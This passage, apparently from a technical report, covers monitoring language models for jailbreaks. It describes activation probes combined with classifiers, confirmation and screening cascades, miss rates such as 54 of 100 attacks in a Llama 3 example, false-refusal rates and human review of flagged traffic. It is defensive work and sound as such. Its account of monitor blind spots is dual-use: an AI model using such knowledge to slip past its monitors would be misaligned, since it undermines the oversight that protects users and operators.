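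Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe on the monitored model's activations and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Their production system therefore pairs a probe with a classifier. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system refuses based on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of production traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those passed on. Some of the refused queries were presumably real attacks, so the rate of false refusals is lower.

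A second check of flagged cases cannot recover attacks that the first detector missed, which in the Llama 3 example are 54 of the 100. An operator can instead send the unflagged cases to the second check and flag a case if either check detects an attack. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls the first arrangement confirmation and the second screening. In one of its screening tests, the true positive rate rose from 88.0% to 92.3%, but the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3%, and 58% of all requests needed the second check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to save computation. Their system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only those in between to a language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language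 model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Human reviewers need context alongside the score, such as the nearest cluster, the most unusual features or the highest-scoring passage, which can help them recognise harmless novelty quickly. Their verdicts also provide the labelled examples that a correction like Chen and colleagues' requires. If reviewers see only flagged cases, those labels will include no missed attacks, so reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged cases.

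Blocking requires the lowest error rate. Anthropic's previous system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and this refusal rate and the computation it required limited its use. At the 5% threshold, the distance detector on Llama 3 has a false-alarm rate at least 50 times the table's limit for blocking, even on familiar text. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors alone in place of supervised safety systems.
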